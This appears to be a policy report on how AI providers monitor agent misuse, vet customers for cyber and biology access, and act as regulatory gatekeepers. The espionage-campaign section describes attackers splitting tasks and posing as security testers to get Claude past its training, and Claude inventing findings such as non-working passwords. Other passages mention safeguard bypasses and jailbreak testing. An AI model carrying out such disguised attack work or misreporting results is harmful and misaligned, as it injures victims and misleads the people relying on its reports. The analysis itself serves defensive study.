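Long sessions also create more chances for error. If a classifier judged every step separately and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, an innocent session of 500 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one flag. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where some designs raised too many alarms and others diluted a small harmful passage by averaging it with everything else. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

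### Keeping the record

A provider can examine part of the record without storing anything, because a request that an agent like Codex sends late in a job can contain most of the job's history. If the provider deletes everything after each reply, it mainly loses the ability to link separate tasks or accounts.

Many business customers have insisted on this kind of deletion. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or replies after processing the request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's safety systems for these customers had judged each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze. Someone asks about a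 weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. A defender might ask any one of these questions, but together they could point to an attack.

The two companies first took opposite approaches. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required prompts and replies to be kept for at least 30 days. The rule also applied on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so customers could not avoid it by buying through a reseller. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

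OpenAI instead previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. If the checks find a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity, but its staff can't read the conversation.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic planned to offer the replacement to enterprise customers from the fall.

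These systems could restore much of the automated detection that zero retention had removed, but they make investigation harder. OpenAI's design relies on customers to investigate alerts and share the relevant content if they choose. That should work when the customer is an honest company with one bad employee or a stolen key. If the customer is the attacker, the provider may have to decide on a suspension without seeing what happened. However, OpenAI reserves the right in its API documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

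Cloud resale can split the evidence further. If someone uses Claude through both Bedrock, where AWS handles the requests, and an Anthropic account, each company sees only part of that person's work and can't easily tell that the other part exists.

### From a warning to a ban

When monitoring links enough suspicious activity to one account, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, tighten its restrictions, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. The company calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some flagged users will be doing valuable defensive work.

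Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as violating its rules on cyber activity. After analysing these accounts, the company concluded that high-risk users differed from the rest in how they organized AI systems to carry out many steps of an attack (orchestration), and no longer in their technical skill. No classifier can detect orchestration from a single prompt.

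A ban takes effect quickly, since the agent's next request fails. It doesn't delete stolen files or stop a program that the agent has already installed on someone else's computer. To limit that damage, the provider has to identify and contact the victims.

### What never reaches the provider

Even complete logs contain only what passes through the provider's systems. When Codex runs a command on a laptop, OpenAI sees only the result that the framework sends back. A dishonest customer could alter the framework to omit results or replace them with false ones. The customer can also run the finished software later without the model.

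A user can also divide work among providers. The company whose model helps write a program may never learn that the user chose the target with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model on a private server. In principle, providers could combine their records, but they would have to share information about customers who are almost all innocent.

Providers often can't see the purpose of a task either. A program that copies every file from a server to another location could be a backup tool or a means of theft. The code may be identical, and a user with bad intentions can lie about what it's for. Better classifiers alone won't solve this, because the text may not show the user's purpose.

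A provider can see and stop more when it hosts the agent framework. With a service such as Anthropic's Managed Agents, it can see the code that ran and the result, without relying on the customer's account. It can shut down the sandbox as well as refuse the next request. The provider loses much of this advantage if the customer connects the service to machines in a private cloud.

OpenAI's monitoring depends on which API and features the customer uses. Its Responses API can keep track of a conversation between requests, but this feature is optional. Without it, the misalignment monitor still checks each request but can't connect them into one history or automatically pause the task. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra at all in its older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

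Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15 of them in production. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person rechecked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Ansari concluded that the 15 are ready only when the company deploying the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, whereas Anthropic faced a much more capable user in 2025.

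### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

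The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code that divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services.

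Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scanning a system to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the activity, not how much the campaign's success depended on the people who designed the framework and picked the victims.

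During the attacks, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The deception got the attackers past Claude's training, and splitting up the work hid its purpose from anyone judging a single task. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, which fits the case for examining long records. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the operation had run before Anthropic noticed.

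Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards, it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic had detected the operation too late to prevent the successful intrusions, but the logs helped it reconstruct what had happened and warn victims.

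According to AI CERTs, a certification company, some researchers urged caution about this account because it had little independent validation. The report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could have compared with their own records. The estimate of Claude's share of the work rests on Anthropic's analysis of request volumes and activity patterns, which outsiders can't repeat. Anthropic also had to correct the report's shorter web version, which first gave the peak as thousands of requests per second.

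These gaps cast more doubt on the exact share and the "first reported" label than on whether agents can do such work. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the same way of operating had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. This time it published technical indicators for several cases. One was a Russian espionage operation whose method of stealing data and delivering malware Microsoft had already described in July.

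Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, in the period that report covers, and it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. That is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it sees only what people do with Claude.

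## How do companies decide who gets their most capable agents?

A provider that monitors traffic for misuse still has to guess why someone wants to break into a piece of software. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began asking customers about their purpose before unlocking their models' strongest hacking abilities. Customers have to show who they are, what work they do and, in many cases, how they protect their own accounts. The companies designed these programmes themselves, although the US government now helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest level of access.

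### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because Anthropic lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* traces the model's skill at hacking to its skill at coding. A model that understands complex software well enough to change it can also find the flaws that attackers use to get in.

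Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The recipients were to use it for defence, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

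By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders can't yet check most of the partners' findings, since publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. The figures for open-source software are easier to judge. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Six independent security firms, with Anthropic in a few cases, examined 1,752 of these reports. They found that 91% described real flaws and 62% described flaws as serious as the model had suggested. Anthropic used these rates to project nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the unchecked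 reports are as accurate as the checked ones.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a larger total of 1,596 disclosed flaws, 97 of them fixed. The count was early, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But a restricted release helps defenders only if they repair their software before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within six to twelve months.

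On June 9, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers that intercept sensitive requests. Claude Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing members and had the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

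### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with identity checks. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, when its strongest model for cybersecurity work was GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone fixing the code or someone attacking it. OpenAI therefore lets people verify their identity and then interrupts their work less often.

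In April, a few days after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reads as an argument against hand-picking who gets access. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply.

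Limiting access to a short list of large organizations keeps out almost all criminals, but also almost all defenders. Identity checks can admit far more defenders, but they don't show what an applicant intends to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse, and the company combines vetting with monitoring. OpenAI also trained a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and limited its first release to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

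The two programmes now look much more alike. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program in the spring and divided it into three tiers in October. The table shows both programmes as of early December 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's own description. A red team attacks its own organization's or a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do.

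| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Identity or business check |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on systems, writing exploits | Background checks, company-controlled devices, evidence of security work |
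| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models | Identity or business check; hardware key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models and access to a specialized one | Individual review; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

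Both companies trust organizations more than individuals. An organization has a registration number, a record of past work and, usually, someone who can discipline a dishonest employee. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for the name of its leader, its approximate size and evidence such as a security certificate or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must show that it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers. But approving a company doesn't establish who is using the agent, which may be why Anthropic caps the number of users in its upper tiers and requires devices that the organization controls.

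Many of the other conditions guard against theft, because a stolen API key is worth more to a criminal if it comes with reduced safeguards. Individuals in Daybreak therefore need a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they also go through a government ID check. Anthropic makes Defense Access members replace API keys every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys from them on December 15.

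After a customer is approved for Daybreak, an owner of its API account must still switch the programme on for a particular project, and each request to a newer model must include a setting to use it. If a request leaves out that setting, the ordinary safeguards apply. This lets a company reduce refusals for its security team while keeping the ordinary safeguards on its public chatbot.

The companies are stricter about members passing access on to others. OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, embed it in a product or relay requests for outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm use its models for clients if the firm gets separate approval, its staff review the results and the clients never prompt the model. Members can also reach Anthropic's two lower tiers through some third-party coding tools after linking their accounts to Anthropic. In April, OpenAI justified such limits on safety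 grounds, saying that it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose when a request arrives through another company's platform.

### One model or two?

After approving a customer, a company can unlock a capability by removing the filters around the model or by supplying a different model. Anthropic removes filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same weights, so any difference in how much they would help a hacker came from the classifiers that served as filters.

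For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI removed the external filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse because of its training. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the two models on requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
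|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model's training already made it refuse nearly everything. The test consists of the kind of work OpenAI reserves for Red, so it shows little about how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. It also measures whether a model complies rather than how well it does the work. In another OpenAI test, where models had to find flaws and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the standard Sol, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter.

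With a separate public model, someone who gets past the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol still faces a model trained to refuse. But the company has to train, test and update another model. Anthropic's arrangement is simpler to maintain and lets the company adjust access without retraining, though it relies more on the classifiers.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Blocking a request outright denies help to legitimate users when the alarm is false. Anthropic instead had Fable 5 hand sensitive requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and told users when it did so. The sensitive categories were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. OpenAI used the same method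 in early 2026, rerouting suspicious cyber requests to GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

Falling back to an older model works well for a customer whose harmless task resembles an attack, since a good older model can often do it, but less well for someone who is paying for the newest model because the older one failed.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback. That average includes sessions spent on everyday tasks such as writing spreadsheet formulas or editing letters, so it is a poor guide to the rate for security researchers or biologists, whose ordinary work falls in the restricted categories. An Anthropic product executive told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would probably be blocked at first, and that the company preferred to release the model early and improve the safeguards later.

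Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find weaknesses in the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such methods entirely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

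### Biology

Biologists had a harder time with Fable 5 than most users because, at launch, it passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including many unrelated to weapons. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough. In one test, its Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on this skill, which could also be used to design a dangerous virus.

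Park reported in Forkast that an August update cut Fable 5's fallbacks on benign biology questions by about 85%. The model still fell back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Scientists can now apply for more access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers the newer model described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

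OpenAI admits only organizations to its equivalent. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, a named person responsible for insider threats, and notice within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that breaks the terms. As in cybersecurity, OpenAI reserves a separate model for the most advanced work. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes plans to give such tools to vetted partners preparing defences against biological threats.

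Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't carry over to biology, or vice versa. A penetration tester in Anthropic's cyber programme faces the same biology safeguards as everyone else, which limits the damage if the company has misjudged someone.

### Identity, country and ownership

Companies also check the identity of API customers who have no interest in hacking or viruses. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organisation" status for developers who wanted its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported in Business Standard that the aim was to reduce unsafe use, and that one government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a series of company names.

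OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently checks a business separately from the person who represents it. A business may have to supply its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. A person needs an original ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI requires these checks only for certain products and models. Anthropic runs a similar ID check through Persona, an identity company, which holds the ID and selfie to keep them off Anthropic's systems.

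An ID shows a person's country but not who owns their employer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China, yet Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic ended this access in September 2025 by barring any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Singapore firm 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access even if all its staff worked in Singapore. If the Chinese company owned only 40%, the firm would not be barred under the 50% rule alone.

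Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that authoritarian governments can legally force companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic was also worried about military uses and about helping a US adversary advance in AI. Anthropic's rule therefore excludes a company because of what its government could make it do, even if the company has never misused a model.

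Anthropic applies similar reasoning when it reviews security teams. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment and the risk of compelled access among the reasons for rejecting an organization. Anthropic also says there that it will be more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are judgements about risk, which an applicant can't resolve with better documentation.

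### Mistakes and appeals

Anthropic and OpenAI both turn away some of the people their programmes are meant to help, or interrupt their access. According to an earlier description of the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake. OpenAI had to remove some Daybreak Blue members' access after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success.

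In a forum post titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI's programme had refused them even though their ID check had succeeded. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly. The researcher suspected a bug, but the application may have failed on some other criterion.

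Another researcher had a better experience. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked this person's work one morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. Two anecdotes can't establish how often either company makes the wrong decision. An internal OpenAI test is firmer evidence that approved users can still have trouble. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model reserved for vetted customers, failed to complete about 43% of the test's advanced requests. OpenAI trained the model's successor partly in response to researchers' complaints.

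Applicants have few ways to challenge a decision. OpenAI may offer a failed applicant another attempt, but its support staff can't overturn the result or explain which check failed. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days and recommends sending stronger evidence. Rejected applicants keep their accounts and access to the ordinary models. Still, an honest applicant who doesn't know the reason for a refusal may not know what to correct.

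### How long the restrictions lasted

Anthropic restricted the general abilities of a Mythos-class model for about two months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the release of Fable 5 in June. Anyone could then use a model of that class for ordinary programming or research. Eight months after the April announcement, users must still pass a check to use the full hacking ability of such a model, but the check has become much easier to pass. In April, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organizations it had selected. By December, an independent researcher with a paid plan, a passport and a phone camera could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic aimed to decide within two days.

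The price also fell, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI shifts its restrictions to newer models as it releases them. Daybreak Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra they face the same safeguards as the public unless their organization also has Red. An individual defender can therefore use the newest model for general work, but must use an older one when the safeguards block a task.

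## Why do regulators turn to API and platform providers?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the rules of their access programmes themselves, and they can change them when they like. A government that wants a say in who uses capable agents could write rules for the users, or for people who publish agent software. Most proposals instead target the companies that run the models or the computers, and the case for this rests on five premises:

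1. A few companies serve most of the capable agents that people use.
2. These companies can observe what customers do with the models.
3. They can withdraw access after a release.
4. They can afford to check customers and monitor use.
5. Courts and regulators can reach them.

If all five hold, a rule on a few companies changes what millions of users can do and costs far less than policing those users individually.

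Nearly all the agents in the 2025 index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All three are American companies, so a US court can fine them or order them to stop. Their users are numerous and often abroad, which makes them harder to reach. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, is unlikely to appear before an American judge, but Anthropic could ban the group's accounts as it found them. Agents also spread responsibility over several companies, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. A regulator who can't tell which company caused a harm has a reason to start with the model provider, because it handles every request.

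The argument's second and third premises fail for models with published weights. The developer of an open-weight model may be a large company that a court can easily reach, but it receives no requests from people who run their own copies, and it can't recall those copies. Many developers of open models publish use policies, but these don't help much either. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) finds that many of these developers would face substantial legal barriers if they tried to enforce them.

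The argument also needs a sixth premise, which its supporters often leave unstated: people the provider turns away can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.

### From structured access to customer checks

The idea of controlling a model by keeping it on a server predates today's agents. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who publishes the file gives away both, but one who keeps it on a server can let people use the tool in limited ways without letting them copy the file.

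Publishing only part of the file doesn't achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, and nobody else could use it at all. Shevlane argues more generally that no amount of technical information enables only the beneficial uses.

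OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let it make finer distinctions between uses. It treated some uses as generally safe, banned others and judged the rest case by case. It could also watch for violations and change the rules later. Shevlane adds that companies need not make these decisions alone, since governments could set standards for who gets access to a model, much as they already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children.

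Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, applied the idea to the computers that train models. They proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify any customer whose use of AI chips passed a threshold, initially about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. The cloud company would verify the customer and its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report customers who matched a government list of high-risk features. They argued that a cloud company can cut off rented computing at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. They expected the burden to be light because few customers trained models on that scale, and those customers usually had to negotiate with a sales team anyway.

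Five months later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed four jobs for cloud companies: securing models against theft, recording how much computing each customer used, verifying what customers told them, and refusing service to those who broke the rules. The paper counts airlines among its precedents because they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Cloud companies could do much of this from billing data, such as the type of chip and the hours of use, without reading a customer's code.

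Both proposals left out the API as most people use it. Egan and Heim set inference aside. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models, noting only that the same methods could help regulate those services too.

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses this gap. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed giving cyber defenders earlier or fuller access to capable models if they apply, pass background checks and log in with a hardware key. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted much of this proposal within about a year. Ansari argues that governments should look beyond training because customers can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer, sampling many answers or building a better framework. The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US order count only training.

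Ansari also judged which of 20 controls would be central in four settings. Ten were central for a cloud platform or model marketplace, seven for a national regulator, five for countries acting by treaty, and one for companies making voluntary commitments. All seven of the regulator's controls are also on the platform's list, including metering use, identifying accounts, filtering replies and suspending customers. A national regulator would therefore mostly be ordering platforms to use controls they already have.

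### Kraakman's four conditions

Lawmakers have long used third parties to prevent misconduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain) covers the use of third parties to prevent misconduct on the internet, where companies that carry, host or index other people's content have often filled this role.

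Kraakman's test has four conditions: penalties on the wrongdoers are insufficient, the gatekeeper's private incentives are inadequate, the gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and legal rules can make it do so at reasonable cost.

Whether penalties are enough depends on the wrongdoer, so the answer is much the same for every kind of gatekeeper. The other three conditions distinguish one kind from another.

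| Gatekeeper | Private incentive to prevent misuse | Power to prevent it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | Real but incomplete | Can stop its own model, but not a rival's or an open-weight one | Low per request, higher for identity checks and reviews |
| Cloud reseller | Probably weaker, since another company's name is on the model | Can stop the requests it handles | Fairly low, because it already bills its customers |
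| Hosted framework | Similar to the API's | Can also stop running code and withhold stored credentials | More to review, but better evidence |
| Open-source framework | Little | Almost none | Very high, since the developer has no accounts to check |

Ordinary legal penalties may deter an employee from using an agent to steal a customer list, because the employee can be found and has a job to lose. They are much less likely to deter foreign hackers who work for their own government. Punishment for a biological attack would come too late even if police caught the attacker. The case for using providers as gatekeepers is therefore strongest for severe harms and for people whom the police can't reach.

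Some of the people who are hard to punish are also the hardest for providers to stop. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 controls adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with state-level resources and none against a state that runs the model on its own servers. A legal duty on providers would probably achieve most against criminals who are hard to punish because they are anonymous or abroad, but who lack the skill or money to get past a provider's checks.

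**Private incentives.** The 2026 access programmes show that companies will restrict their best models even when no law requires it. A provider linked to a major attack could lose customers and face lawsuits. But too much caution hurts a provider more directly than too little. A security firm that the provider blocks by mistake can take its business elsewhere, whereas a hospital that loses its files to a criminal using an agent may not be the provider's customer.

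*Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) recounts how courts and legislatures speculated that market incentives would lead internet platforms to police bad actors, and feared that liability would chill innovation. The platforms ended up with almost no liability.

Evidence about AI companies gives some reason to doubt that assumption. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) found that model providers had no safeguards for some of the uses their own terms prohibited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient, although the framework promised identity checks for users with "high output needs" and strict limits on access to the weights. Neither finding shows how the companies behave in late 2026, but both show that companies can make written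 promises with little to support them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead reward developers who join a private oversight scheme by shielding them from injury lawsuits over what their users do. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped from their servers. The shield could attract companies that fear unpredictable lawsuits, but it would remove an incentive to prevent harm by users, and the scheme's rules would have to replace that incentive.

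Regulators turn to model API providers partly because these providers can refuse a user's next request. No other gatekeeper has more control over a closed model. Whether a refusal prevents harm depends on what the user can get from a competitor or an open-weight model.

A large cloud reseller has similar power over its traffic and can add its own controls to the model maker's. Ansari reports that Google's cloud scans images sent to Anthropic's models for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters, and that it logs prompts and replies for 60 days on certain advanced models, regardless of the model maker's policy.

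Unofficial resellers are much weaker gatekeepers. These relays, sometimes called shadow APIs, pass customers' requests to models that other companies run. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 of their endpoints by asking for obscure facts that a particular model reliably knows or doesn't know. Seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites another audit in which 45.83% of model identity checks failed. These studies are about cheated buyers, but the endpoints that passed matter more for gatekeeping, because their customers probably did reach the advertised model and the relay may have been the only business that could identify those customers.

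A hosted framework gives its provider the most complete control over a single task, but a customer who wants to avoid that control can run a framework on their own computer and connect it to the same model's API. If a duty covered only hosted frameworks, careful wrongdoers would have a reason to switch. Placing the duty on the API would cover both arrangements.

**Reasonable cost.** Egan and Heim expected a light burden, but that expectation doesn't apply to an API. They were thinking of customers like the developer of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. According to Ansari, a developer can qualify for OpenAI's first paid tier by spending $5. Fully investigating that customer's owners and finances would cost far more than the customer pays.

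The burden of checking customers becomes reasonable if it rises with the risk. Egan and Heim suggested a similar approach for cloud computing, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones for customers training the largest models. For an API, the thorough checks could apply to people who want a model with fewer safeguards, as they already do in the companies' own programmes.

### Why open-source frameworks are the weakest control point

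Suppose a law required every agent framework to verify its user's identity and block attacks on computers the user doesn't own. The developer of an open-source framework could add both checks to the next version, but users could keep the old version, delete the checks or download a copy that someone else had altered. The framework runs on the user's computer, so the developer wouldn't know the checks were missing and would have no account to suspend.

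Shevlane calls controlling software on a user's own machine "an uphill struggle", even when the developer is trying to keep the software closed. *Structured Access* describes technical methods such as encrypting a model's weights so that it works well only with a secret key, and making a model fail if someone alters it. These methods work by making software hard to understand or change, but an open-source framework comes with readable code and a licence to modify it.

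Frameworks are also easy to replace. Training a leading model takes scarce chips and a lot of money, but a basic framework only has to send text to a model, run the commands the model returns, and repeat. A competent programmer can write one, and the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment greatly improved its own framework.

Rules for frameworks could still protect honest users. A framework that runs commands in a sandbox by default will prevent some accidents, because most people never change the settings. A code host such as GitHub could also remove a project designed for crime. This would inconvenience people who can't build their own, but neither measure would stop a determined attacker.

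Codex CLI illustrates the difference between the layers. OpenAI can block an altered copy at the API if it still uses the company's models, but has no control over a copy that the user connects to an open-weight model on a private computer.

### How far does the comparison with banks go?

Advocates of customer checks often cite banks, which must identify their customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the use of this approach for AI computing as "a natural extension of its success in finance."

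Egan and Heim recount a less flattering history. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks began to report far more, and customers became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some people split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. Lawmakers eventually made structuring itself a crime. Other customers hid behind shell companies, which still hamper enforcement.

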